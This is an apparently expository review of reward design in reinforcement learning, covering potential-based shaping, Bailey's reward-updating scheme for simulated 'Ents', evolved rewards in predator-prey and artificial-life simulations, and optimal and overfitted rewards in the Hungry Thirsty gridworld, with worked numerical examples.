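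Fixing the scale still leaves many different reward functions with the same best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes which policy is best, known as potential-based shaping. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state $s$, with zero for any state that ends the task. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ then earns an additional

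$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a forager's world has three states: a plain, a hill, and a berry bush where the task ends. From the plain, the forager can push through thorns to the bush for a reward of 1, or climb the hill for a reward of 0 and then walk down to the bush for a reward of 2. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the plain and the bush have potentials of zero. The table compares the original rewards with two shaped versions that give the hill opposite potentials.

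| | Original | $\Phi(\text{hill}) = 5$ | $\Phi(\text{hill}) = -5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, plain to hill | 0 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| Reward, hill to bush | 2 | −3 | 7 |
| Reward, plain to bush | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total value of the hill route | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total value of the thorny route | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The hill route is better by the same margin every time, but someone who saw only the rewards would say that the second animal loves hills and the third hates them.

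Shaping works because the animal loses on leaving a state whatever reward it gained on entering it. If an experimenter adds a reward of 4.5 for reaching the hill and subtracts nothing for leaving, the animal does best to walk up and down forever. That earns about 23.7 in total, against 6.3 for climbing once and then eating. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, shaping is the only addition to the reward that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

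In Bailey's formula, coins are a goal in their own right, so lowering their coefficient can change which policy is best. The coin reward is a little like shaping, because it adds reward when an Ent gains a coin and subtracts the same amount if the Ent drops it, but it subtracts nothing while the Ent holds the coin. With a potential of 0.3 times the number of coins held and $\gamma = 0.99$, shaping would add 0.297 when an Ent picked up a coin, subtract 0.003 at every later step while the Ent kept it, and subtract the remainder at death. After discounting, these deductions would cancel the initial reward exactly, so the Ent would have no lasting reason to leave food for a coin.

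Two reward functions with the same best policy can lead to different results, because a learner may never reach that policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates of what each action is worth. Better starting estimates can help a learner find a good policy sooner, which matters for a population that may die before then, as the Ents with fixed rewards did. A new reward function might save a population by giving it a better goal or by making the old goal easier to learn, and survival alone doesn't show which happened.

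The coin coefficient ended at its ceiling of 1 with both strengths of vitamin, so its final value does not distinguish between them. Even without the ceiling, the final coefficient would not measure the benefit, because RULE ignores the size of a surplus. The birth coefficient started at its ceiling and could only stay there or fall, so its ending near 1 in every surviving population is weak evidence that 1 was a good value.

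### What the rewards reveal about goals

To show why updated rewards do not reveal the goals behind them, Bailey imagines a population in which the reward for eating rises to 1 while all the others fall. This may happen because survival now depends on getting as much food as possible, which is the obvious interpretation, or because a whole population concentrating on eating starves out a second species that competes with it for space. In the second case, the advantage driving the change would be less competition for space, which the population might have gained in some other way.

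*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated predators and prey. Each animal inherited four reward weights, for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators. The weights started near zero and changed by mutation. Each animal learned its own policy from scratch, so its weights affected its own behaviour, which is not true of the Ents.

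Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, as one would expect. But in two of the five runs under the standard conditions, the weight for seeing predators became mostly positive, and the prey in those runs also evolved a strong reward for seeing one another. In another run, the prey split into two coexisting lineages. One mostly had a positive weight for predators and stayed in larger groups, while the other had a negative weight, lived more alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. Kanagawa and Doya interpret these as two defences against the same threat. Someone who saw only the positive weight might have concluded that predators benefited the prey.

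An evolved reward weight may also not reflect a danger. In a separate world without predators, an animal lost 10 units of energy when it hit a pitfall. This was a serious loss, since prey typically need 10 to 20 units to survive, but no fear of pitfalls evolved. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that fear depends on a threat that hunts.

These results support Bailey's argument, but his conclusion that hidden goals stay hidden is too strong. The rewards alone do not identify the goal, but an experimenter with a simulator has other evidence. In his example, the experimenter could remove the competing species and run the population again. If the reward for eating no longer rose, competition would be the likely explanation. Kanagawa and Doya could tell their two lineages apart by measuring group sizes and how the animals turned near predators.

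The ambiguity matters more when a reward function is used in a new world. Suppose half the berries on a plain are ripe and the animal can't tell which before it bites. One reward function gives 1 for every berry, and another gives 2 for a ripe berry and 0 for an unripe one. A berry is worth 1 on average under both, so the animal prefers a root worth 1.5 under either function. On an island where 90% of the berries are ripe, a berry is still worth 1 under the first function but averages 1.8 under the second, so the animal prefers berries to the root only under the second.

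Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data determine only the average reward for each action, the learned reward can take any value wherever that action has different effects in the new world. Their result covers reward functions inferred from data, but survival on the plain could not distinguish the two berry rewards either. RULE's seven components leave less room for this kind of ambiguity because a short formula can express fewer differences.

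### Vitamins that arrive late

Experiment 4 tested whether a population could acquire a habit, whereas the coins challenge required it to give one up. Bailey trained new Ents in a world without coins, so they never learned to collect them. He kept the coin component in the reward function but made it a dormant component by setting its coefficient to 0.001, and he set the expectations at random between −0.001 and 0.001. Ordinary coins then began to fall in one run and vitamins in another, both at the fast rate from the coins challenge. Learning and RULE were on, and genes could not change.

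Ents picked up a few of the useless coins by chance, but the coefficient and the collection rate stayed near zero for all 20,000 seconds. With vitamins, both began to rise within about the first 2,000 seconds, and the coefficient reached its ceiling at about 15,000. By then the Ents had spread out across the area where the vitamins fell and were picking them up quickly.

A few lucky Ents could have started this process. A single coin or vitamin was worth 0.001, as much as the highest starting expectation, so almost any mother who had picked one up would pass on a higher coefficient. Vitamins, unlike coins, also gave these mothers extra energy, so they became ready to breed more often and more newborns inherited the increase. The shared policy then learned to collect vitamins.

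Bailey concludes that RULE has the potential to respond appropriately to novel conditions. The results support this, but he describes only one run of each kind. If chance alone decided whether a coefficient rose substantially, with even odds, the expected pattern would appear one time in four. Bailey also did no vitamin run with the coefficient held at 0.001. The Ents already received a reward of 1 for a birth, and vitamins made births more likely, so ordinary learning might have led them to collect vitamins anyway. The delay between a vitamin and a birth would make this harder, because the Ents discount future rewards steeply.

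The size of the steps raises another doubt. Under the rule from the main experiments, the stability limit for a coefficient of 0.001 is 0.001/25, or 0.00004. It would take about 25,000 steps of that size to reach 1, and fitting them into 15,000 seconds would require a birth every 0.6 seconds in a single line of descent. The actual steps must therefore have been far larger, though the modeller does not report them. Above the limit, a small early lead can grow by itself. The direction of the change is still informative, because the coins did not rise in the same way, but the climb all the way to 1 is not.

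The stated test also included poison, which the Ents were supposed not to take up in harmful amounts. Neither run used any, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a population would learn to avoid a harmful object it had never seen.

The vitamins were also only partly new. An Ent's vision identifies the kind of object each line of sight has hit, from a fixed list that already included coins. An Ent could also observe how many coins it held, and the reward function had a term for them. The action for picking things up already existed, and Ents could use it on fruit. The population had to discover that coins were worth approaching, which tests transfer to changed conditions within the same simulator. A harder test would use an object that is not on the list, or one that is useful only after some action the Ents have never had a reason to combine with it.

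### Adding components during a run

A modeller could add many dormant components to cover more possibilities, but each adds a coefficient that can rise by luck. Bailey discusses letting the reward function grow instead. The simulation would detect a new phenomenon, perhaps because it exceeds some threshold of surprise, and add a component for it. He leaves open how to do this in practice.

Once the phenomenon was recognised, the new component would still need a quantity to measure, a starting coefficient and an expectation to compare the quantity with. The Ents would also need to be able to perceive the phenomenon, or the policy couldn't learn to seek it out. A surprise threshold provides none of these, and the modeller would still have to define surprise.

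Recent work has automated parts of the process, mostly outside simulated ecologies. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evolves how the weights of four components change during training, but the components stay the same. Language models can also write new terms. In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025), a language model writes extra reward terms to add to the original ones. Every 100 rounds of training, it is given the amount of reward each component has produced and adjusts the rules for weighting them. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives a language model the training results of earlier reward functions and has it write whole new ones. The model is told to aim for a higher task score than any earlier function achieved, so someone must first define that score.

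EvoRS is the closest match to what Bailey had in mind. Li and colleagues use this automated designer to revise a language model's rewards during training. Every five training steps, it examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault, and proposes several changes. These can alter the criteria, how each criterion produces a score, or how the scores combine. EvoRS tries each proposal on the same saved responses and adopts one only if it corrects the fault without making worse any rewards that were working.

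Li and colleagues also give an example of why adding a component may not be enough. Suppose a model has learned to put unsupported statistics in its answers. A new criterion for supporting claims may barely lower an answer's score if it is one of many, whereas a penalty specifically for unsupported statistics can lower it a lot. A new component in RULE could likewise have little effect if it had the wrong form.

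EvoRS has two advantages that a simulated ecology doesn't provide. Its designer is a language model that can already judge good writing to some degree, and EvoRS can test a change on old responses before adopting it. The Ents can't replay their history to test a change, so a bad component in their reward function may cause deaths before anything corrects it.

Another way to avoid guessing the components is to reward reproductive success directly. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes rewarding an agent for every related set of genes still alive, in proportion to how closely it matches the agent's own. The modeller would still choose this goal, but the agents would have to discover for themselves that eating, breeding or helping relatives serves it. The experiments have yet to be done, and Bailey's objection to rewarding only surviving offspring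 also applies here.

### Firms, creators and cities

Bailey suggests that RULE could model other systems if a modeller recasts them as survival problems. He admits that the analogies can be strained, but expects RULE to work where many decision-makers compete for limited resources and have different experiences. The table lists his proposals, with a dash where he does not give a counterpart.

| In the simulated ecology | Firms | Content creators | Cities |
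|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Money | Users' attention | People, funding and natural resources |
| Running costs | Wages | – | – |
| Reproduction | Expansion | Audience size | New infrastructure |
| Death | Bankruptcy | – | Loss of people and economic decline |

Inheritance is the hardest part of each analogy. An Ent's offspring is a separate Ent with its own coefficients, but a firm that opens another factory is still one firm. To use RULE, a modeller would need something that carries a firm's priorities into a new firm, such as spin-offs founded by former managers, and evidence that successful firms produce more of them. Similarly, a content creator who gains a larger audience hasn't produced a new creator. Imitation is the obvious candidate for inheritance among creators, but a newcomer can copy only what a successful creator visibly does, and the reward behind that behaviour remains unknown.

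Cities seldom produce new cities or die. Bailey suggests that such agents could periodically replace themselves with updated versions once they meet some resource condition. This weakens the mechanism that makes RULE work. Suppose two cities have a reward for building stadiums, which drain their budgets. One builds fewer than expected, stays solvent and qualifies for three updates, each of which lowers its stadium coefficient. The other builds more than expected and qualifies for one update, which raises its coefficient. The average coefficient falls, as it should. But the second city now has a stronger reward for building stadiums, and no offspring of the first city will replace it.

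The shared policy would reduce this problem among the Ents, because everyone's behaviour follows the average of the rewards. Real cities have separate governments that learn from their own records. A modeller could give each simulated city its own policy, but RULE's results come entirely from a population with one shared policy, so they are little evidence of how RULE would perform with separate ones.

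The modeller would also have to choose the reward components again. A simulated firm might have rewards for profit, market share, reputation or the size of its workforce, and the bankruptcy rules would determine much of what it had to do to survive. By Bailey's argument, nobody could check the resulting coefficients against the goals of real firms, because those goals are hidden. The modeller could instead fit the simulation to an industry's record up to a change in the tax on its products, then test whether it predicts the firms' later behaviour better than a model with fixed rewards does.

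## Ackley and Littman's artificial world: does survival show that inherited goals are good?

Bailey used survival to measure whether a population's rewards had worked. More than thirty years earlier, Ackley and Littman (1991) had built a simulated ecology on the same principle, described in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*. Their agents inherited a neural network that evaluated situations, and they learned how to act from its evaluations. Populations that could both learn and evolve lasted longest. Later in these runs, though, agents had begun to inherit good behaviour directly. The inherited evaluations then mattered less, so a population can do well even if its goals are poor.

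### Two inherited networks

*Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) describes the world as a two-dimensional grid with food, predators and hiding places. An agent could move only to one of the four neighbouring squares, where it might eat, be eaten or find nothing. It died if its energy ran too low and could reproduce once it had saved enough. Offspring were mutated copies of one parent or a mixture of two parents close to each other.

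Each agent inherited an evaluation network, which turned what the agent could sense (including its own energy) into a number for how good its situation was. This network's weights stayed the same for life. A separate action network chose the agent's moves. The agent inherited only the starting weights of the action network, and learning then changed them.

1. The evaluation network scores the current situation $s_t$.
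2. The algorithm compares the score with the one from the previous step. The change is the reinforcement signal, $r_t = E(s_t) - E(s_{t-1})$.
3. If the score has risen, the algorithm makes the last action more likely in similar situations. If it has fallen, it makes that action less likely.
4. The adjusted action network chooses the next move.

If an open square scores 0.2 and a square next to food scores 0.5, moving towards the food gives a signal of 0.3, and moving away again gives −0.3. The signal has the same form as potential-based shaping with $\gamma = 1$, so an agent can't build up reward by walking in circles. But each signal depends only on the current and previous scores, so an agent learns to cross a bad stretch of ground to reach food only if its evaluation network already gives better scores along the way.

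Unlike an Ent, each agent trains its own action network, so an agent that inherits a bad goal learns bad behaviour itself. The modeller also doesn't list reward components. The modeller still chooses the evaluation network's inputs, but the network can respond to any combination of them.

The two systems also differ in what parents pass on. RULE is Lamarckian, meaning that offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life, whereas Ackley and Littman's agents passed on only the genes they were born with. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, a popular book that draws on conversations with Ackley, describes a separate system in which Ackley and Littman compared the two kinds of inheritance, using about a million individuals, and the Lamarckian version found solutions almost twice as good. Those individuals were solving a set problem, however, so the result concerns how quickly evolution can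 search, not whether a population survives.

### Learning and evolution, together and apart

Ackley and Littman ran populations with both learning and evolution, with learning alone, and with evolution alone. Their measure was roughly the average time to extinction over many runs. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations with both lasted longest, those with learning alone lasted almost as long, and those with evolution alone died out much sooner.

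The strong result for learning alone makes it harder to credit survival to good inherited goals. With evolution off, selection could not refine the evaluation networks over the generations, yet these populations lasted almost as long as those that also evolved their goals and starting behaviour.

The baseline for all of these comparisons is a population with neither evolution nor learning, which shows how long agents last when they can't improve. If food is so plentiful that random movement keeps them alive, long survival in the other conditions is little evidence that evolution or learning helped.

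Two methods can also have the same average survival time but very different patterns of survival. Suppose half the populations under one method die at step 1,000 and the rest are still alive when the experimenter stops at step 10,000. The average is 5,500 steps, the same as for a method under which every population dies at step 5,500. A survival curve, which plots the share of populations still alive at each step, would show the difference.

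*Survival Dynamics Of Neural And Programmatic Policies In Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such curves, which the original study lacked. It rebuilds the 1991 world as open-source code, runs 4,000 independent trials, and replaces the neural networks in some agents with lists of if-then rules that can still learn. With both learning and evolution, rule-based agents survived about 202 steps longer on average than neural-network agents. Even with learning alone, rule-based agents lasted about 74 steps longer than neural-network agents that had both. A difference in survival can therefore come from how agents represent their behaviour as well as from their goals.

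### When good behaviour makes goals unimportant

Ackley and Littman looked for signs of selection in the genes that affected how agents approached food. If a gene matters for survival, harmful mutations to it tend to disappear, so the gene stays similar across the population. In early generations, the genes for judging nearness to food stayed fairly constant while those for the starting behaviour varied. Later, this pattern reversed.

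They interpreted the change as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a population survive long enough for an inherited form of the learned behaviour to evolve. Mitchell and Forrest also describe a simpler demonstration by Hinton and Nowlan, in which each individual had to find the one correct setting of 20 connections among about a million possible settings. Some individuals were eventually born with the correct setting, but only when individuals could make random guesses during their lives.

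A forager's berry count shows why selection on goals would weaken. Suppose a forager lives for 100 days, eats one berry on each day it approaches bushes, and takes 20 days to reverse its behaviour through learning.

| Behaviour at birth | Judgement of being near berries | Berries eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores bushes | Good | 80 |
| Ignores bushes | Indifferent | 0 |
| Approaches bushes | Good | 100 |
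| Approaches bushes | Indifferent | 100 |
| Approaches bushes | Bad | 20 |

A forager born ignoring bushes gets 80 more berries with the right goal than with an indifferent evaluation network, but one born approaching them gets no extra berries. This is because an indifferent network gives a signal of zero, which leaves the good behaviour unchanged. Mutations can then damage the goal without reducing the amount of food the forager gets.

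Good inherited behaviour protects harmful goals from selection less than it protects useless ones. In the last row, a forager that judges berries to be bad will gradually unlearn its inherited behaviour, so selection should still remove such goals unless learning is very slow.

The genetic evidence fits this but doesn't prove that the goals became bad. Greater variation suggests that selection on the goals had weakened, but the average goal could still have been good. Mitchell and Forrest add that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

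An experimenter could test the goals directly by taking evaluation networks from late in a run and giving them to newborns with random action networks. If these newborns starved while others with early evaluation networks learned to eat, the experimenter could conclude that the goals had decayed. This decay might not harm the population until the food changed and its members had to learn again.

### From survival to a good reward function

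Someone who concludes that a population's rewards are good because the population survived is relying on several premises:

1. The rewards affected what the agents did.
2. What the agents did affected whether the population survived.
3. Other rewards would have worked less well in the same world.
4. Lasting until the end of the run is the right standard for calling a reward good.

Inherited behaviour can make the first premise false, as may have happened late in Ackley and Littman's runs. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) ran a population of thousands for a million steps without any rewards. The agents' neural networks changed only by mutation from parent to offspring. If a population can survive without a reward function, survival can't prove that a reward function is good.

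The second premise can fail because of body size, abundant food or luck. The Ents that evolved smaller bodies may have survived as much because of their size as because of their new rewards. On a plain covered in berries, a forager can wander at random and still eat. Luck had a large effect in Hamon and colleagues' experiment, where five populations differed only in their random seeds and three collapsed after several generations.

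A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem* (Palak, 2026), gives a reason to doubt the third premise. Palak simulated sheep and wolves and measured how long both species lasted. There was no statistically significant difference between a reward for surviving and one based on the animals' energy and water levels. Animals that followed hand-written rules, with no reward function, did about as well as trained ones. A world like this can't do much to distinguish good rewards from mediocre ones.

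Survival can mean different things for an individual and for a population. In Kelly's account, Ackley edited the genes of some evolved creatures so that they could use resources the others had missed. Individually, the edited creatures did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller. None of these populations died out, though Ackley doubted that the species could last more than 300 generations. Kelly doesn't say how many runs Ackley did, so this is anecdotal evidence that a change can help individuals while shrinking their population.

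The end of a run is also arbitrary. Ackley and Littman followed one long-lived population through its "success and ultimate demise". If they had stopped earlier, they would have recorded it as a survivor. Stopping early can also hide an effect. Olson (2013) writes in *Evolution isn't over until you click stop* that he nearly concluded that random attacks by predators don't cause prey to evolve swarming, but longer runs showed that they do, weakly.

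Survival is still evidence that the rewards are good, but its value depends on how often a population with bad rewards would survive in the same world. Suppose that on an easy plain, 95% of populations with good rewards survive and so do 90% of those with bad ones. Ten survivals in ten runs would multiply the odds that the rewards are good by only about 1.7. On a harsh plain where the figures are 90% and 10%, a single survival would multiply the odds by 9. The coins challenge was informative because every population without RULE died.

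### The case for using survival

The main argument for measuring success by survival is that the modeller doesn't have to decide what the agents ought to do. Hamon and colleagues avoided scoring their agents on preset tasks because they wanted to see what would emerge without such tasks. An agent in their world reproduced if it kept its energy above a threshold for long enough, and they did not rank agents by performance.

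Two ways of life emerged and coexisted. Some agents travelled long distances and ate whatever they passed, while others stayed near food and left much of it uneaten, which allowed it to spread. The researchers then placed 50 evolved agents alone in small test worlds and recorded how often each ate when food was in view. Nine ate less readily when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. A modeller who scored agents by the food they collected would have given these nine lower scores, although their restraint could preserve food for their offspring.

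This is a good objection to imposing a simple task score, but Hamon and colleagues still had to tune their settings to find a stable world, since food and population could both grow exponentially and then crash. They analysed one surviving run in detail and a second more briefly. Their results show that restraint can evolve under these rules, but not how often it would, because an estimate of that would have to include the populations that collapsed.

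Ackley and Littman's small test worlds offer a better model for judging goals than their long simulation does. When they let agents reproduce in a test world with plenty of food, average food consumption rose, which suggests that competition makes agents greedier. The survival of the original population could not have shown this. An experimenter could similarly test whether a reward is good by holding the world constant and replacing only the reward.

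### Building fitness into the reward

A modeller could also reward survival and reproduction directly. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes a fixed reward derived from inclusive fitness, which is an agent's ability to survive and to reproduce its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

A reward is aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness. Inherited rewards can lose this property as the population changes. If most foragers share food, for example, a reward for sharing may help its owner, but it may harm its owner once many foragers take food and give none back. Abrantes and colleagues argue that when all the agents are learning and evolving, there is no clear fixed point that evolved rewards would settle on. This is another problem for judging rewards by survival, since the same reward may help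 one generation and harm a later one.

Their own reward is meant to stay aligned because it refers to gene survival itself, not to any particular way of achieving it. They don't claim it is the best reward to learn from. It is also possible only in a simulation, where the program can read each agent's genes and assign rewards accordingly.

In two simple worlds, agents trained this way were better at surviving and reproducing their genes than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm. The two groups differed in learning method as well as in the source of their goals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the reward. Comparing several rewards under the same learning algorithm would isolate it.

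### How large the world is

A population's size can decide whether it survives even if its members' goals stay the same. Suppose every founder has a 90% chance that its line of descent will die out, independently of the others. With 10 founders, the whole population dies out about 35% of the time. With 100, it happens about three times in 100,000. The goals are no better in the larger population, though almost every run would count as a success. (A drought that hit every line at once would reduce this advantage.)

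Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used a simulator to study the effects of environment and population size. As in Hamon and colleagues' world, the agents had no rewards and evolved only by mutation and selection. They needed water and energy, and had to collect a material called biomass before they could reproduce. The grids ranged from 64 by 64 squares to 1,024 by 1,024, and the largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents.

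In one experiment, agents that went inland for resources had to return to water. Those with a compass developed long journeys much more effectively than those without one, but less reliably in small worlds. Agents that could see evolved better foraging and attacking, and this effect was also more reliable in larger worlds. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, an account of the same research, explains that in small worlds, early accidents or harmful mutations could eliminate a useful behaviour after it appeared. Larger populations had more time to recover.

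Bejjani and colleagues increased the starting population in proportion to the area of the grid. This keeps the agents equally crowded at the start, but the comparison can't separate the effect of more agents from the effect of more space. Agents can travel far only if the grid is large enough, whereas a population's recovery from bad luck depends mainly on how many agents it has. An experimenter could separate the two effects by putting the same number of agents on grids of different sizes.

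The results are a reason to repeat small reward-updating experiments at larger sizes, but we can't predict the outcome from them. A larger population of Ents might survive long enough to reduce its coin reward in conditions that killed a small one. It might also survive without changing its rewards, in which case reward updating would help less than it did in the small world.

### Real terrain with simulated animals

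In his thesis, Palak also tested whether his trained sheep and wolves could live on unfamiliar maps. He trained them on terrain generated with Perlin noise, which produces random patterns with smooth, connected patches. The sheep had to move between water and three kinds of grass that regrew at different rates, while the wolves hunted them. He then placed the trained animals on maps derived from Google Earth images of Stelvio National Park and found no significant reduction in how long the ecosystem lasted.

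This is useful evidence that the policies had not merely learned the quirks of the generated maps. It is weaker evidence that the change made no difference, because he stopped every test at 4,000 steps and compared the maps by how often runs lasted that long. An ecosystem that would have lasted 5,000 steps counted the same as one that would have lasted 50,000. In a small sample, even a large effect can also fail to reach statistical significance. With ten runs on each of two maps, for example, a fall from ten successes to six would have a p-value of about 0.09 in an exact two-sided test, above the usual threshold of 0.05, even before any correction for testing several maps.

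Only the map had become more realistic. Grass still grew back at a constant rate until it reached its maximum, every animal lost one unit of energy per step, and any animal that stepped into water died. The experiment therefore tested transfer to new conditions in the same simulator, even though the images showed a real place. It also used policies that were already trained, so it gives little evidence about whether the training rewards would suit animals that had to learn in the park from the start. Predicting how real sheep and wolf populations change would require measuring growth rates, water needs and hunting success in the park, then comparing the predictions with the actual changes.

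## The Hungry Thirsty gridworld: rewards fitted to one world and one learner

Simulated ecologies take so much computing that researchers seldom compare more than a few reward functions in one. Hungry Thirsty is much smaller, with one agent on a grid of 36 squares, and researchers have tried thousands of reward functions in it. A reward that works well for one learner often works badly for another, so success in one simulation is limited evidence that a reward is good.

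*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) introduced the Hungry Thirsty gridworld. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the agent has to go through gaps in the walls. At each step it can move, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food, and only if the agent isn't thirsty. Eating ends hunger for one step, while drinking ends thirst until it returns, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step.

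The success measure counts the steps on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking adds nothing to this score, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes unable to eat.

The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations of values between −1 and 1. Each agent lived for 75,000 steps, with food and water in randomly chosen corners that stayed the same throughout its life.

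### The optimal reward

For Singh and colleagues, the optimal reward is the one that leads a given learner to the highest expected success over a given range of worlds. A longer paper from 2010, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, writes this as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\,\{F(h)\}$$

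- $A$ is the agent, including its learning algorithm and settings.
- $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could use, and $r_A$ is one of them.
- $E$ is a world drawn from the set $\mathcal{E}$ with probabilities $P$. In Hungry Thirsty, the worlds differ in which corners hold the food and water.
- $h$ is the history of one whole life, in which agent $A$ learns from reward $r_A$ in world $E$.
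- $F(h)$ is the success measure applied to that life.

The two expectations average over worlds and over chance events within a life, and $\arg\max$ picks the reward with the highest average.

If $\mathcal{R}_A$ includes a reward equal to the success measure, then by definition the optimal reward can't do worse than that reward. Whether another reward does better depends on the learner. An agent with unlimited time, a reliable algorithm and full information could learn the best behaviour from the success measure alone. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limits.

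### Why rewarding water helps

The agents in Hungry Thirsty use Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just observed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the next state. When the agent first eats, only the estimate for eating rises. The estimate for the preceding step rises on a later visit, and so on back along the route. An agent that is thirsty at the food must walk to the water, drink, walk back and eat. If the water is 16 steps away, as it can be on this grid, this takes 34 actions. The agent also has only a $0.9^{16}$ chance, or about 19%, of getting back before thirst returns. With a reward for meals alone, it therefore gets very little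 evidence that drinking is useful.

The best reward Singh and colleagues found was −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. Drinking while hungry raises the reward by 0.04 immediately, so the agent can learn to drink without waiting for the next meal.

Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward penalised thirst, but success peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only penalties close to that value helped. With some other rewards, agents were thirsty far less often but spent too little time eating.

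The negative rewards for hunger probably also help by encouraging exploration. The agent's estimates start close to zero, so an action that has just earned −0.05 looks worse than one it hasn't tried. Singh and colleagues suggest this is why a reward of zero for hunger and a positive number for meals did very badly. The benefit depends on where the estimates start, because if they started at −10, the same reward would make familiar actions look better than untried ones.

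### Other worlds and other limits

In 2010, Singh and colleagues showed that the best reward changes with the conditions of an agent's life. In their Boxes world, the agent had to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. Some agents lived for 10,000 steps with food always available, while others lived for 20,000 steps with food only in the second half. In both cases, the best reward gave a hungry agent more when a box was half-open than in other hungry states. The half-open state gave 0.1 or 0.2 in the shorter life and −0.01 in the longer one, where most other hungry states gave −0.05. The agents with the longer life practised opening boxes before any food was available.

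In another simulated world, a bird looked for worms at the ends of three corridors. Each time it ate one, the next appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned its route using a model built on the assumption that its current observation was all it needed to know, so the model could not represent a hidden worm.

| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the success measure) | 1.1 |
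| Zero for everything (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found | 408.7 |

Using the success measure as the reward did worse than giving no reward, because the bird kept expecting worms where it had found them before. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and doing things the bird had not done recently at 0.989, which made the bird search the corridors systematically. A bird that remembered where it had already looked would benefit much less from this bonus.

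### Two worlds and two learners

In a simplified version of Hungry Thirsty, changing the learner can reverse the ranking of two rewards. Food and water are at opposite ends of a corridor, which takes one step to cross in the near world and three in the far world. One drink allows four meals, and each drink or meal takes one step. Both agents start thirsty at the food end.

Reward A, the success measure, gives 1 for each meal. Reward B gives 1 for each meal and 0.5 for each drink. One agent plans seven steps at a time, carries out the plan and then makes another. The other plans for the highest average reward over a very long life.

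| Meals per 100 steps | Near world, A | Near world, B | Far world, A | Far world, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step planner | 57 | 57 | 0 | 29 |
| Long-run planner | 57 | 57 | 36 | 0 |

In the far world, the seven-step planner needs three steps to reach the water, one to drink and three to return. Its first meal would come on the eighth step, beyond the end of its plan, so under A it has no reason to move. Under B it walks to the water and drinks four times, for a reward of 2. It then plans to walk back and eat four meals for a reward of 4, which is more than the 3.5 it would get from seven more drinks.

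The long-run planner can calculate that a round trip is worthwhile under A, because it yields four meals in 11 steps. Under B the same trip earns 4.5, or 0.41 per step. Drinking forever earns 0.5 per step, so the agent stays at the water and never eats. In the near world the trip takes seven steps and earns 0.64 per step, so B does no harm there. An experimenter who tested only the near world would have no evidence for choosing between the rewards.

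If the two worlds are equally likely, the seven-step planner does better with reward B, averaging 43 meals against 29 with A. The long-run planner does better with A, averaging 47 meals against 29 with B. Across both planners and both worlds, A averages 38 meals and B averages 36.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues called a reward overfitted to some learning contexts if it beats an alternative in those contexts but loses to it over a wider range. A context includes the learning algorithm, its settings and the world. By this definition, B is overfitted to the seven-step planner. A reward can therefore be optimal for one learner and still be overfitted if people intend to use it with others.

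### Comparing 5,196 rewards

Booth and colleagues used a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes on each of 5,196 reward functions, and repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates. They scored each reward function by how often its agents were not hungry during training.

They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. These algorithms were slower to train, so the comparison used 107 rewards written by practitioners that specified the task correctly when food and water were in neighbouring corners.

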